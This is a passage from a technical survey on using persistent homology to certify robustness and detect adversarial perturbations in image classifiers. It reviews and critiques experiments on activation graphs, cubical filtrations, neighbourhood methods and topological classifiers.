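| Allowed bottleneck distance | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Rank Network, certified | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% | 74.6% | 51.3% |
| PersLay, under attack | 84.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

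On this scale, the average distance between diagrams of two different classes ranges from 2.7 to 19.4, so a radius of 1 is substantial. PersLay was more accurate on unaltered data but lost most of its accuracy after changes 100,000 times smaller than that. Its figures are upper bounds on its robustness, since a better attack could lower them, while the Stable Rank Network's certificates are lower bounds. Agerberg and colleagues suggest that the geometry of diagrams may partly explain PersLay's loss of accuracy, because a diagram stays very close to the original when points are added near the diagonal. However, the attack edited the diagrams directly. Someone who can only move the 1,000 original points may be unable to produce those diagrams, so the figures probably overstate how easily such a person could fool PersLay.

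These certificates concern class labels for synthetic point clouds, and they measure change in the persistence diagram. Agerberg and colleagues did not test images, text or detectors. Stability can in principle extend such a guarantee from the diagram to the points. If the points are a network's activations, extending it to the pixels of a photograph would again require a useful Lipschitz constant for the network.

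A certificate that no pixel change within ε can alter a detector's "clean" verdict on a clean photograph would also force the detector to classify every adversarial version within ε as clean. A detector that catches small attacks therefore cannot be stable around clean inputs at the scale of those attacks, so some step between the pixels and the verdict must turn a small change into a large one. Detectors that work on activations rely on the attacked network to do this.

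## Experiments on the activation graph of a single input

An activation graph represents how a network processes a single input. Its nodes are the neurons, and each connection between two neurons is an edge weighted by the size of the signal that the input sends along it. Because the graph can cover every layer, it can in principle record a small change in the pixels after the network has amplified it. The experiments below date from 2017 to 2022, and all use image classifiers that are very small by current standards.

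### Building the graph

Suppose neuron u has activation h_u, and the connection from u to neuron v in the next layer has weight w_uv. The edge between them then has weight

φ(u, v) = |w_uv · h_u|

In the first layer, the activations are the pixel values. The formula takes the absolute value because a strong negative signal, which suppresses the next neuron, can matter as much as a strong positive one. A convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across the image, must first be converted to a weight matrix. For a 2×2 filter on a 3×3 image, this matrix has 4 rows and 9 columns, with at most four non-zero entries per row. The graph omits edges with weight zero.

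The filtration adds the strongest edges first, so the threshold starts at the largest edge weight and falls towards zero. A neuron enters together with its strongest edge. When two components merge, the one that appeared later dies. Because the threshold falls, births have higher values than deaths, the reverse of what happens with point clouds. A component's lifetime is its birth value minus its death value.

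A network with two input neurons, two hidden neurons and one output neuron is enough to show this. Its hidden neurons use the ReLU function, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The table gives the edge weights for two different inputs.

| Edge | Connection weight | Edge weight for inputs (1, 0.5) | Edge weight for inputs (0.7, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1–h1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
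| x1–h2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| x2–h1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| x2–h2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| h1–output | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.553 |
| h2–output | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.426 |

For the inputs (1, 0.5), the hidden activations are 1.0 and 0.5. The first component, containing x1 and h1, appears at 0.9, and the output neuron joins it at 0.7. A second component, containing x2 and h2, appears at 0.4 and merges with the first at 0.3, when the edge from h2 to the output enters, so the second component has a lifetime of 0.1.

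For the inputs (0.7, 0.8), the hidden activations are 0.79 and 0.71. Now x2 and h2 appear first, at 0.64, and the second component consists of x1 and h1. It persists from 0.63 to about 0.43, twice as long as before. The network's output hardly changes, falling from 1.00 to 0.98. The diagram shows that the signal now takes two routes of similar strength instead of one dominant route.

As with point clouds, the components depend only on a spanning tree, in this case the one with the largest total weight. The two weakest edges only create loops. In a plain layered network, edges run only between neighbouring layers, so no three neurons are all joined to one another. The graph therefore has no triangles to fill the loops, and every loop lasts until the end of the filtration.

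Doubling both inputs of this network would double every edge weight and every lifetime. A detector with a fixed lifetime threshold may therefore respond to an image's contrast as well as to the path its signal takes through the network.

### Four rules for handwritten digits

In *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, Thomas Gebhart and Paul Schrater tested activation graphs on MNIST, a set of grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Their network had one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers, and classified 98.7% of digits correctly. Its largest layer had 25.7 million connections, so they kept only the strongest 1% of edges in each layer.

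They used the Carlini-Wagner attack to push each of 50 images towards each of the nine wrong digits, producing 450 adversarial images. In one version the attack only had to cross the decision boundary, and the average Euclidean distortion was 1.83. In a high-confidence version the wrong digit's score had to exceed the others by a wide margin, which raised the average distortion to 3.54. They used another 550 clean images for training and 450 for testing.

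Two inputs can have the same persistence diagram even though their signals run through different neurons. The detectors therefore also use the persistent subgraph, which consists of the neurons and edges in the components whose lifetime exceeds a threshold λ. In the toy network, λ = 0.15 keeps the second component for the input (0.7, 0.8) and drops it for (1, 0.5).

Gebhart and Schrater tried four rules:

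- Maximum node matching records which neurons turn up most often in the persistent subgraphs of each digit's training images. It flags an input if its neurons best match a digit other than the one that the network predicts.
- Average node matching takes the mean of the match scores for all ten digits, and flags an input whose mean is more than one standard deviation above the clean average. The rule came from the observation that adversarial images tended to match every digit unusually well.
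- Average edge weighting compares the mean weight of the persistent edges with the clean average, again with a margin of one standard deviation.
- Edge counting flags an input whose persistent subgraph has more edges than the median of the training counts plus a high percentile of those counts.

The table shows the accuracy of each rule on the 900 test images, half of them adversarial. Guessing would give 50%.

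| Rule | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 | High-confidence attack, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum node matching | 68.3% | 78.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% | 92.5% |
| Average node matching | 88.5% | 47.8% | 47.6% | 48.1% | 93.8% |
| Average edge weighting | 91.4% | 93.1% | 85.7% | 78.8% | 95.0% |
| Edge counting | 96.9% | 81.6% | 78.6% | – | 98.4% |

Edge counting did best. It missed 10 adversarial images and flagged 18 clean ones on the low-confidence attacks, and missed none and flagged 14 clean ones on the high-confidence attacks. The stronger distortion made detection easier for every rule at λ = 0.1, as Gebhart and Schrater had predicted.

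The detectors use H0, the connected components, although the abstract attributes the result to subgraphs that generate "the first homology group", which would normally mean loops (H1). Gebhart and Schrater found H1 of little use for detection because almost all the loops last to the end of the filtration, so their deaths carry no information.

### How much depends on the threshold

The results vary sharply with λ. When λ drops from 0.1 to 0.05, the accuracy of average node matching falls from 88.5% to 47.8%. At the lower value, it flags more clean images (52 of 450) than adversarial ones (32 of 450). Maximum node matching improves with the same change in λ.

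Gebhart and Schrater give no rule for choosing λ. They scored each value on the test images and highlighted the best result, so the headline accuracy is optimistic. Edge counting also used a different percentile for each attack, the 90th for the low-confidence images and the 95th for the high-confidence ones, which an operator could not have chosen without knowing the attack in advance.

It may be possible to set the threshold for edge counting, λ, using clean images alone. Once λ rises above 0.1, the clean images have no persistent edges left, while the adversarial images still have some. However, the two groups differ only near λ = 0.1, and that value depends on the scale of this network's weights and activations, so another network would need its own.

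The formula for average edge weighting flags images whose average is unusually high, but according to the accompanying text, adversarial images have lower averages, so one of the two is presumably a misprint. The false alarm counts are also puzzling. Both attack sets share the same 450 clean test images, so the number of false alarms should be the same in both trials. For average node matching it is 45 both times, but maximum node matching at λ = 0.1 flags 235 clean images in one trial and 61 in the other. The paper does not explain this difference, which matters because a detector's usability depends on its false alarm rate.

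The 450 adversarial images come from only 50 originals, so they are also less varied than attacks on 450 different images would be. Nine attacks on one clearly written 7 may succeed or fail together. Gebhart and Schrater wrote that they could not envision a white-box attack that would do much damage to their detectors, but they didn't try to build one.

### What 14 false alarms mean in use

In its best result, edge counting missed no attacks and raised 14 false alarms on 450 clean images, a false-positive rate of 3.1%. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, as in the earlier example, the detector raises about 311 false alarms for each correct flag even if it catches every attack, so about 0.3% of its flags are correct.

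With so few clean images, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.9% to 5.2%. The share of correct flags would then be between 0.5% and 0.2%, a difference that doesn't matter in practice. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. A test on 450 clean images cannot establish a rate that low, because even if none of them had caused an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.7%.

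The detector may still be useful if a flag only triggers a slower second check, since an operator may be willing to run that check on 3% of all inputs. That rate is much harder to justify if a person has to look at each flagged image.

### What random noise does to the graph

Any detector of this kind needs to be tested on harmless changes too, since blur and sensor noise also alter the activation graph. Gebhart and Schrater (2019) included such a comparison in *Adversarial Examples Target Topological Holes in Deep Networks*. They took 2,000 test images from MNIST and 2,000 from Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They attacked each image with Carlini-Wagner, PGD and an older method, L-BFGS, and made another version by adding random noise until the network misclassified the image.

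For each image, they merged the persistent subgraphs into one graph, counted its neurons and computed the eigenvalues of its Laplacian. The Laplacian is a matrix with each neuron's total edge weight on the diagonal and the negatives of the individual edge weights elsewhere. They expected attacks to fragment the activity, giving the graph more neurons and smaller eigenvalues. The table shows the MNIST averages for two of their networks. Its last column is the product of the previous two.

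| Input | Neurons, linear network | Neurons, convolutional network | Mean eigenvalue, convolutional network | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 457 | 1,825 | 0.82 | 1,497 |
| L-BFGS | 708 | 3,285 | 0.48 | 1,577 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1,100 | 3,724 | 0.39 | 1,452 |
| PGD | 813 | 3,433 | 0.46 | 1,579 |
| Random noise | 765 | 3,387 | 0.85 | 2,879 |

Attacks enlarge the graph considerably, but so does random noise. A detector that used only the number of neurons would flag the noisy images along with the attacked ones, without distinguishing between them. An operator might still want to know about these noisy images, because they also fooled the network.

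The layer sizes suggest a simple explanation for the enlargement. The linear network has 1,100 neurons, made up of 784 input pixels and 316 others, and the convolutional network has 3,724. The Carlini-Wagner graphs have exactly these average sizes, with no variation between images, so they include every neuron in the network. Most of a clean MNIST image is black, and a black pixel has value zero, so all its edges have weight zero and drop out. Any perturbation that turns the background very slightly grey brings those pixels back, together with the neurons that they feed. The clean average of 457 for the linear network fits this explanation, because it equals the 316 other neurons plus 141 pixels, which is roughly the number that the strokes of a digit cover.

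The eigenvalues support the same conclusion. A matrix's mean eigenvalue is the sum of its diagonal divided by its size, so here it is the average total edge weight per neuron. Multiplying it by the number of neurons gives a measure of the total signal, and this product hardly differs between clean and attacked images. The attacks seem to have added many neurons that carry almost no signal. Averages cannot prove this, but they show that a detector on MNIST should have to outperform one that only counts non-black pixels. This objection applies less to the 2017 detectors because they discarded the weakest 99% of edges.

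Gebhart and Schrater also trained a support vector machine to recognise an image's true class from the edges in its persistent subgraphs. It recovered the true class for 56.3% to 96.6% of the attacked images, depending on the network, dataset and attack. However, its training set contained the clean originals of the attacked test images. For one network on Fashion MNIST, accuracy reached 96.6% on attacked images but was only 83.2% on clean images it had not seen. The result therefore mainly shows that an attacked image's graph still resembles the graph of its original, and a defender does not have the original.

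A revised version, *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton, 2019), appeared four months later. It added a variant of AlexNet, a larger convolutional network, trained on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. It also compared each attack with random noise of equal Euclidean size, which is fairer than adding noise until the network fails. Attacks and noise affected the subgraphs differently. An attack increased the number of edges for all the images on one of the smaller networks, but for only 80% on AlexNet.

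Gebhart and colleagues did not find, for any class, that the edges an attack adds also tend to occur in the graphs of clean images from the target class. This overlap would be expected if, for example, an attack turned a 3 into an 8 by activating the network's representation of an 8. They concluded that attacks alter the activity that the original image causes and do not imitate the target class. This would explain why maximum node matching, which relies on traces of the original class, can work. Neither version of the 2019 paper reports a detection rate, so it remains unclear how well a detector would perform on the larger network.

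### Under-optimised edges

Engineers can often remove most of a trained network's connections without losing accuracy. From this, Morgane Goibert, Thomas Ricatte and Elvis Dohmatob hypothesized in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* that clean inputs travel along a small number of well-trained "highway" edges, and that adversarial inputs spread into "under-optimised" edges that training never made useful.

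To find them, they compare each weight W after training with its initial value W_init, and keep the edge if

|W| − |W_init| < quantile(q)

where q is the fraction of edges to keep in that layer. A weight that grows from 0.05 to 0.90 scores 0.85 and drops out of the graph. One that shrinks from 0.30 to 0.10 scores −0.20 and probably stays. The choice depends only on the network, so every input has the same candidate edges and only their weights φ differ. The 2017 detectors did nearly the opposite, keeping the edges that carried the strongest signals for each input.

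*Detecting by Dissecting*, an undated poster on the same project by Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob, instead uses the size of the change, |W_init − W|. The two rules can select different edges. A weight that training reduces from 0.30 to zero scores −0.30 under the paper's rule and is among the first kept, but scores 0.30 under the poster's rule and may be excluded. When q is small, the paper's rule keeps connections that training shrank ahead of those it left alone, though both groups might be called useless to clean inputs.

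The remaining edges enter in order of signal strength. The sliced Wasserstein kernel, computed from 50 directions, compares the resulting H0 diagrams. A one-class support vector machine, which needs no adversarial examples for training, then learns a boundary around the clean diagrams and flags anything outside it as suspicious.

Goibert and colleagues tested this detector on four datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They used networks including LeNet, a small convolutional network, and ResNet, a deeper one with connections that skip layers.

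| Dataset | Network | Edges kept (q) | Layers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 2.5% | all |
| Fashion MNIST | LeNet | 5% | all |
| SVHN | ResNet | 27.5% | last convolutional and linear layers |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 30% | last convolutional and linear layers |

These experiments used only adversarial images that fooled the network, generated with PGD, Carlini-Wagner and the Boundary attack. None of the clean test images was the original of an attacked image, which avoids the overlap in the 2019 experiments.

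The experiments compared the topological detector with two established ones. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's activations lie from the average for a class, after allowing for how the activations normally vary together. The local intrinsic dimensionality detector uses distances to nearest neighbours to estimate how many independent directions the data occupy around an input. The topological detector had the highest AUC in every combination except on CIFAR-10, where the results were similar. The significance of this result depends partly on how well the two baselines withstand attackers who know how they work.

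Goibert and colleagues show most of these results as charts but give exact values for PGD on SVHN with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255). The last column below gives a detection rate calculated from the AUC, assuming that clean and adversarial scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Detector | AUC, trained on clean images only | AUC, trained on both kinds | Attacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate, clean training |
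|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence diagrams | 0.873 | 0.884 | about 49% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.776 | 0.835 | about 28% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.712 | 0.772 | about 20% |

The topological detector clearly outperforms the others, and its 80% confidence interval for the AUC with clean training does not overlap theirs. Training it on examples of attacks improves it little, so it depends less on prior knowledge of the attack. At a threshold that flags 5% of clean images, it would still miss about half of the attacks.

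The comparison has some weaknesses. Goibert and colleagues chose each detector's settings by cross-validation. If they judged the settings by AUC, this step required adversarial images, even though the final training did not. They also set the Mahalanobis detector's input noise to zero, which disables a step meant to separate normal from abnormal inputs more clearly.

### Topology against the raw graph

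The most informative baseline in the paper is Raw Graph, which uses the same under-optimised edges and the same type of classifier but lists the edge weights instead of computing homology. On the two LeNet networks, Raw Graph was competitive with the Mahalanobis and intrinsic-dimensionality detectors. It fell behind on the harder tasks, and the persistence diagrams did better overall. Goibert and colleagues had presented Raw Graph in the poster as one of their own two methods, so they did not design it as a deliberately weak baseline.

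Since the diagram is computed from the same edge weights, its advantage must come from presenting them in a form the classifier can use. A one-class support vector machine compares raw graphs edge by edge, and the graphs have so many edges that most of the differences between two clean images are unrelated to an attack. A diagram leaves out the positions of the neurons and keeps only the thresholds at which components appear and merge.

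Other summaries also ignore the positions of neurons. One could sort the edge weights or record their histogram, ignoring how the edges connect. If either worked as well as the persistence diagram, the connections between edges would not explain the diagram's performance. Comparing the diagram with Raw Graph can't test this, because Raw Graph both lacks topology and keeps every position. Raw Graph also had to use the value of q that worked best for the persistence diagrams.

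Goibert and colleagues also tried a much simpler summary, the number of points in the diagram. A detector using only this number matched the full method in the two simplest settings but did worse on the ResNet for CIFAR-10. If the simplest settings are MNIST and Fashion MNIST, black backgrounds could again be part of the reason, since on those datasets the graph includes the first layer and a faint change to the background can add neurons and components. That explanation is much less plausible for colour photographs, especially as the ResNet graphs leave out the early layers. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore better evidence that the full diagram is useful, although the topological detector did no better than the established ones on that dataset.

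### Do these edges cause the vulnerability?

Several experiments support the choice of under-optimised edges. On CIFAR-10, the detector had a higher AUC with these edges than with well-optimised ones. According to the poster, they also did better than random selections of the same size. Under-optimised edges therefore probably carry a useful trace of an attack, but the trace could appear there even if the attack did its damage elsewhere.

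Removing the edges is a more direct test. Goibert and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network, the sensitivity of an output to an input is the sum of the products of the weights along each active path between them. In the toy network, the path from x1 through h1 contributes 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and the path through h2 contributes 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, for a total of 0.69. The total for x2 is 0.14 + 0.48 = 0.62. If an attacker raises both inputs by ε, the output rises by 1.31ε. Without the weak connections x1–h2 and x2–h1, it would rise by 1.11ε, or 15% less.

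Pruning can therefore reduce sensitivity, but the strong paths still account for most of the sensitivity in this example. Pruning may also increase sensitivity if it removes paths with negative products, which partly cancel the positive ones. When Goibert and colleagues pruned a LeNet trained on MNIST and attacked it with PGD, some degrees of pruning seemed to help, and 67% looked the most promising. They describe the effect cautiously and note that earlier studies of pruning and robustness had reached no clear conclusion. If under-optimised edges were the main source of vulnerability, removing them should have had a larger and more consistent effect.

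### Other models and harder data

A detector trained on clean images should also detect attacks made for a different network. To test this, Goibert and colleagues created attacks on separate LeNets with the same design, kept those that fooled these LeNets, and gave them to the original networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The topological detector again did better than the two established ones. An image that fooled a separate LeNet did not necessarily fool the original network, so this test also covers some failed attacks.

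Goibert and colleagues next used adversarially trained networks, which learn from attacked images to resist them. Attacks that still succeed against such a network tend to be unusual. The topological detector performed almost as well as on ordinary networks, whereas the Mahalanobis and intrinsic-dimensionality detectors lost accuracy. They took this as evidence that all types of adversarial input use under-optimised edges, but the experiment used only PGD, so it supports a narrower conclusion.

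The weakest results come from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. Goibert and colleagues used a ResNet trained by others and did not have its initial weights, so they could not compute how much each weight had grown. They selected edges by final weight alone and tuned the settings separately for each attack. The topological detector still did clearly better than local intrinsic dimensionality against PGD. Against Carlini-Wagner and the Boundary attack, both detectors could barely tell clean images from adversarial ones, even with this tuning.

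## Experiments on the shape of the image and its neighbourhood

An activation graph depends on the connections in the network under attack. Other methods compute persistent homology from the image's pixels alone, or from a cloud of points around the input. Detecting an attack from pixels alone is harder, because the attacker's changes are small until the network amplifies them.

### The cubical filtration

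Otter and colleagues describe how to build a cubical complex from a greyscale image. Each pixel is a point that enters the complex at a threshold equal to its brightness. Edges join horizontal and vertical neighbours, but not diagonal ones, and each square fills a block of two by two pixels. The following nine-pixel image has a dark ring around a bright centre.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
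| Top | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Middle | 40 | 200 | 30 |
| Bottom | 20 | 30 | 20 |

At threshold 20, the four corners appear as separate components. At 30, three of the pixels between them enter and join the corners into one chain, open on the left. The last pixel of the ring enters at 40 and closes the chain, so a loop is born. The loop dies at 200, when the centre enters and the four squares fill the ring. The H1 diagram therefore contains the single point (40, 200), and the H0 diagram contains (20, 30) three times and (20, ∞) once.

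Raising only the left pixel from 40 to 250 erases the loop, because the ring is still open when the centre enters. But if an attacker with a budget of 8/255 changes all nine pixels, the loop still lasts at least from 48 to 192. Pixel-level topology is therefore much more sensitive to large changes to a few pixels than to small changes to every pixel.

The result also depends on how the software treats diagonal neighbours. Turkeš, Nys and colleagues (2021), in *Noise robustness of persistent homology on greyscale images, across filtrations and signatures*, describe another common construction, in which each pixel is a square and squares that touch only at a corner count as connected. If only the four side pixels of the example were dark, this construction would give one component with a loop, while the first would give four separate components. For colour images, *CuMPerLay* (2025) suggests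 using the individual colour channels. Converting the image to greyscale is simpler but hides any perturbation that shifts the colours and leaves the grey value unchanged.

### What ordinary noise does to the diagram

Turkeš and her co-authors asked whether the stability theorem makes topological features robust to noise in practice. They took 1,000 MNIST images, trained support vector machines on 70% of them, and tested these on the other 30% after each of 16 changes, such as rotation, dimming and several kinds of noise. They compared six filtrations. The table lists the changes that made a classifier lose at least 35% of its accuracy for at least one way of summarising the diagram.

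| Filtration | What sets a pixel's threshold | Damaging changes, besides salt-and-pepper and shot noise |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Dark or light | None |
| Greyscale | Brightness | Brightness, contrast, Gaussian noise |
| Density | Number of dark pixels nearby | None |
| Radial | Distance from the top left corner | Rotation, translation, stretching |
| Vietoris-Rips | Distance between dark pixels | Brightness, stretching |
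| Distance-to-measure | Average distance to the nearest dark pixels | Brightness, stretching |

Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, damaged all six. Shot noise, which makes the strokes of a digit uneven, did too. A classifier that used the raw pixels lost no accuracy under any of the three kinds of noise, though it did badly on rotated and shifted digits. It was also far more accurate on clean images than any single topological summary.

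The distances between diagrams explain this pattern. The table below gives averages for the greyscale filtration, using the Wasserstein distance of order 2 between diagrams.

| Change to the image | Euclidean distance between images | H0 distance | H1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90° | 2,708 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 20 | 413 | 92.0 | 34.2 |
| 5% of pixels turned black or white | 1,104 | 454 | 77.2 |

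Rotation moves nearly every stroke but keeps the components and loops, so the diagram hardly changes. Noise changes the diagram much more, even though it changes the pixels much less. The averaging in distance-to-measure reduces this effect. With 5% salt-and-pepper noise, the H0 landscape moves by 35.5 under the Vietoris-Rips filtration and by 6.3 under distance-to-measure.

The choice of summary also affects how much short-lived features count. The persistence image, a popular summary, plots each feature by its birth and lifetime, replaces the point with a small bell-shaped bump, and adds up the bumps on a fixed grid. Long-lived features are usually given more weight. Turkeš and colleagues weighted each bump by the square of the lifetime and compared how much a single feature of lifetime ℓ affects the squared distance from an empty diagram. The effect grows as ℓ² for the diagram, ℓ³ for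 a landscape and ℓ⁴ for their persistence image. A feature that lasts one tenth as long as another therefore has 1/100 of the effect in the diagram and 1/10,000 in the persistence image, which makes this summary a poor choice if an attack mainly creates short-lived features.

### Why a detector needs a noisy control group

A detector may respond to any disturbance, as the neuron counts did in Gebhart and Schrater's noise experiment. Testing it therefore requires a third group of images, with random noise of the same size as the attacker's perturbation, and a separate false-positive rate for that group. Suppose a detector flags 95% of attacks, 3% of clean images and 60% of noisy ones. If a tenth of honest users' images are noisy, it flags 8.7% of their images, almost three times the rate on clean images.

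Noise doesn't always weaken a topological signal. Mironenko, Burnaev and Barannikov (2026) found in *The density of cross-persistence diagrams and its applications* that adding noise to one of two clouds of images can make the clouds easier to tell apart.

### Sampling a neighbourhood

A neighbourhood method measures how an input's activation vector lies relative to others. The designer passes a reference set of clean images through the network and selects the k activation vectors nearest to the input's own. The pairwise distances among these k + 1 points define a Vietoris-Rips filtration, which gives a persistence diagram for that input. Slightly perturbed copies of the input could replace the reference images.

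Local intrinsic dimensionality, one of the baselines in Goibert and colleagues' experiments, is a simpler summary of the same neighbourhood. If the neighbours lie at distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ rₖ, the estimate is

LID = −1 / (average of ln(rᵢ / rₖ))

Neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 give an estimated dimension of about 3.5. Distances of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give about 10.5. The second estimate is higher because most neighbours in a high-dimensional space are almost equally far away. The method flags inputs whose surroundings have an unusually high dimension. It remains a standard comparison. For example, *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) cites it and the Mahalanobis detector as existing methods in its tests on adversarial images.

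In the undergraduate mathematics thesis *Neural Network Adversarial Perturbation Analysis and Detection*, Liu (2026) proposes to improve on such methods by adding loops. Liu describes local intrinsic dimensionality as a function of the H0 diagram, which is not literally true because the diagram does not record which point is the input. For example, points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have one H0 diagram, with deaths at 1 and 2, but the dimensionality estimated from two neighbours is 1.8 at the first point, 2.9 at the second and 4.9 at the third.

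### Liu's detector

Liu takes activation vectors from the last hidden layer and divides them into groups of 25, each vector from a different image, so the detector tests images in batches. Liu calls each group a local neighbourhood but does not select images that lie near one another.

The distance between two activation vectors x and y is

D(x, y) = 1 − |corr(x, y)|

where corr is the correlation of their coordinates. This ignores overall scale, which avoids the problem of activation graphs that respond to contrast. It also ignores sign: (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have correlation −1 and so distance 0. Liu proves that the resulting complexes match those of ordinary distances between normalised vectors, but the proof leaves out the absolute value and so does not cover the distance that the detector uses.

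The remaining steps are a Vietoris-Rips filtration, persistence images for H0 and H1, and a support vector machine. Liu reports an AUC of about 0.95 on MNIST, Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The attacks were Carlini-Wagner and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, much as PGD does.

Liu measured how far attacks and natural noise each moved the H1 diagram from that of clean images, to separate the two. The table gives bottleneck distances for the fully connected layers, from first to last.

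| Dataset and layer | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0.082 |
| MNIST, second | 0.101 | 0.111 | 0.158 |
| CIFAR-10, first | 0.048 | 0.054 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-10, second | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.017 |
| CIFAR-10, third | 0.067 | 0.034 | 0.009 |

On CIFAR-10, attacks moved the diagram more than noise did in all three layers. On MNIST, they did so only in the first layer, and noise had the larger effect in the second. These figures from the thesis conflict with Liu's conclusion that attacks consistently exceed noise in these layers. The table also lacks the distance between two separate groups of clean images, so it is hard to judge whether 0.118 is large.

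The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 per pixel, which Liu calls comparable to the Carlini-Wagner perturbations. Without clipping, its Euclidean size on an MNIST image is about 5.6, three times the average of 1.83 that Gebhart and Schrater measured for their low-confidence Carlini-Wagner images. If Liu's attacks were similar in size to theirs, the comparison was unfair to the detector. That would make the CIFAR-10 result more impressive and may explain the failure on MNIST.

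The H1 distance also grew with the attacker's budget, from 0.088 at a budget of 0.05 to 0.35 at 0.5, while the H0 distance stayed between about 0.04 and 0.05. This supports using loops, although a budget of 0.5 is half the brightness range, and a change that large would be easy to see.

The classifier failed completely on two attacks absent from its training, PGD and a version of BPDA that Liu adapted to the detector. BPDA replaces steps that lack useful gradients with smooth approximations. Liu then reduced the persistence images to five numbers and added artificial training examples, made by reflecting known attacks through the average of the clean data.

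| Input | Average size of activation vector | Flagged by original detector | Flagged by revised detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3,500 | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2,144 | 100% | 100% |
| BIM | 2,591 | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| FGSM | 2,792 | 86.1% | 88.9% |
| PGD | 11,627 | 0% | 100% |
| BPDA | 11,428 | 0% | 100% |

The attacks in the training data made the network less active and less confident than usual, whereas PGD and BPDA made it much more active and confident. Reflecting the known attacks probably helped because it produced examples with high activation and confidence. Liu acknowledges that the revision required prior knowledge, so the final 100% is not a result on unseen attacks. An upper limit on the size of the activation vector might have caught both PGD and BPDA, and it should be among the baselines. The sample may also have been small, since 86.1% and 88.9% match 31 and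 32 groups out of 36.

### The convergence argument

Liu also argues that, with enough data, the detector becomes Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other detector has a lower error rate. The argument combines three known results. First, as a cloud gains independently drawn points, its diagram approaches the diagram of the region they are drawn from. Second, similar diagrams have similar persistence images. Third, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel approaches the lowest possible error as its training set grows.

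These results can't be combined as written. The convergence result for diagrams makes the bottleneck distance small, but the result for persistence images requires the 1-Wasserstein distance to be small, and that can be much larger than the bottleneck distance.

The argument also uses n for both the number of points in a cloud and the number of clouds. In Liu's procedure every cloud has 25 points, so only the number of clouds can grow. Even with larger clouds, the error bound would fall slowly. For n points on a k-dimensional surface it is proportional to (ln n / n)^(1/k), so with k = 10, going from 25 points to 4,096 reduces it by only about a third.

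One can still make the weaker claim that, given enough independent labelled groups, the support vector machine approaches the best possible classifier for persistence images of 25-point clouds, for the mix of attacks in its training data. Liu presents the support vector machine as evidence that the features carry information and does not recommend it as a defence.

### Topological features inside a classifier

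In the Leiden University master's thesis *Persistent homology in robust image classification*, Czernek (2025) tested whether cubical persistence makes the classifier itself harder to fool. Czernek converted CIFAR-10 images to greyscale, computed their persistence diagrams and fed summaries of the diagrams to a ResNet18 alongside the original images. Czernek then measured accuracy on clean images, on a version of the dataset with common corruptions such as blur and noise, and under APGD, a self-tuning form of PGD.

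| Model | Clean | Corrupted | APGD, maximum norm 8/255 | APGD, Euclidean norm 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 86.2% | 51.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| With persistence images | 84.9% | 53.4% | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| With Betti curves (feature counts at each threshold) | 82.7% | 49.2% | 12.0% | 18.9% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet18 | 86.7% | 69.4% | 61.0% | 68.4% |

The persistence-image model is the fairest comparison with the plain ResNet18, because both were trained on images altered in the same ways. The Betti-curve model was also trained on cropped, rotated and partly erased images, which may explain some of its advantage.

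Even the small gains may be overestimates. Czernek computed the topological features with standard image-processing and topology libraries. If no gradient passed through that step, APGD could optimise its attack only through the image branch of the network.

On images with ordinary noise, the topological models did up to 63% better than the plain ResNet18 when the noise was impulse (similar to salt-and-pepper) and up to 41% worse when it was Gaussian. The Gaussian result agrees with the weakness that Turkeš and colleagues found in the greyscale filtration.

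### Cleaning text images

In *TopoReformer*, Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues (2025) use topology to clean images of text before a recognition system processes them. Their system starts with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The reconstruction omits any perturbation that the code cannot represent.

Ordinary autoencoders learn by minimising the reconstruction error. A topological autoencoder also has to preserve the shape of the data. For each batch of training images, the method computes the distances between images and the distances between their codes. It then finds the edges that determine the persistence diagram of each cloud and penalises any difference in their lengths:

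L = ½ Σ (image distance − code distance)² over the images' edges + ½ Σ (image distance − code distance)² over the codes' edges

For H0 these edges form a minimum spanning tree. Suppose images a, b and c have distances ab = 1, bc = 2 and ac = 2.5, and their codes have distances 1, 2.6 and 2.2. The images' tree consists of ab and bc and contributes ½ × (2.6 − 2)² = 0.18. The codes' tree consists of ab and ac and contributes ½ × (2.5 − 2.2)² = 0.045. Training would pull the codes of b and c together and push those of a and c apart.

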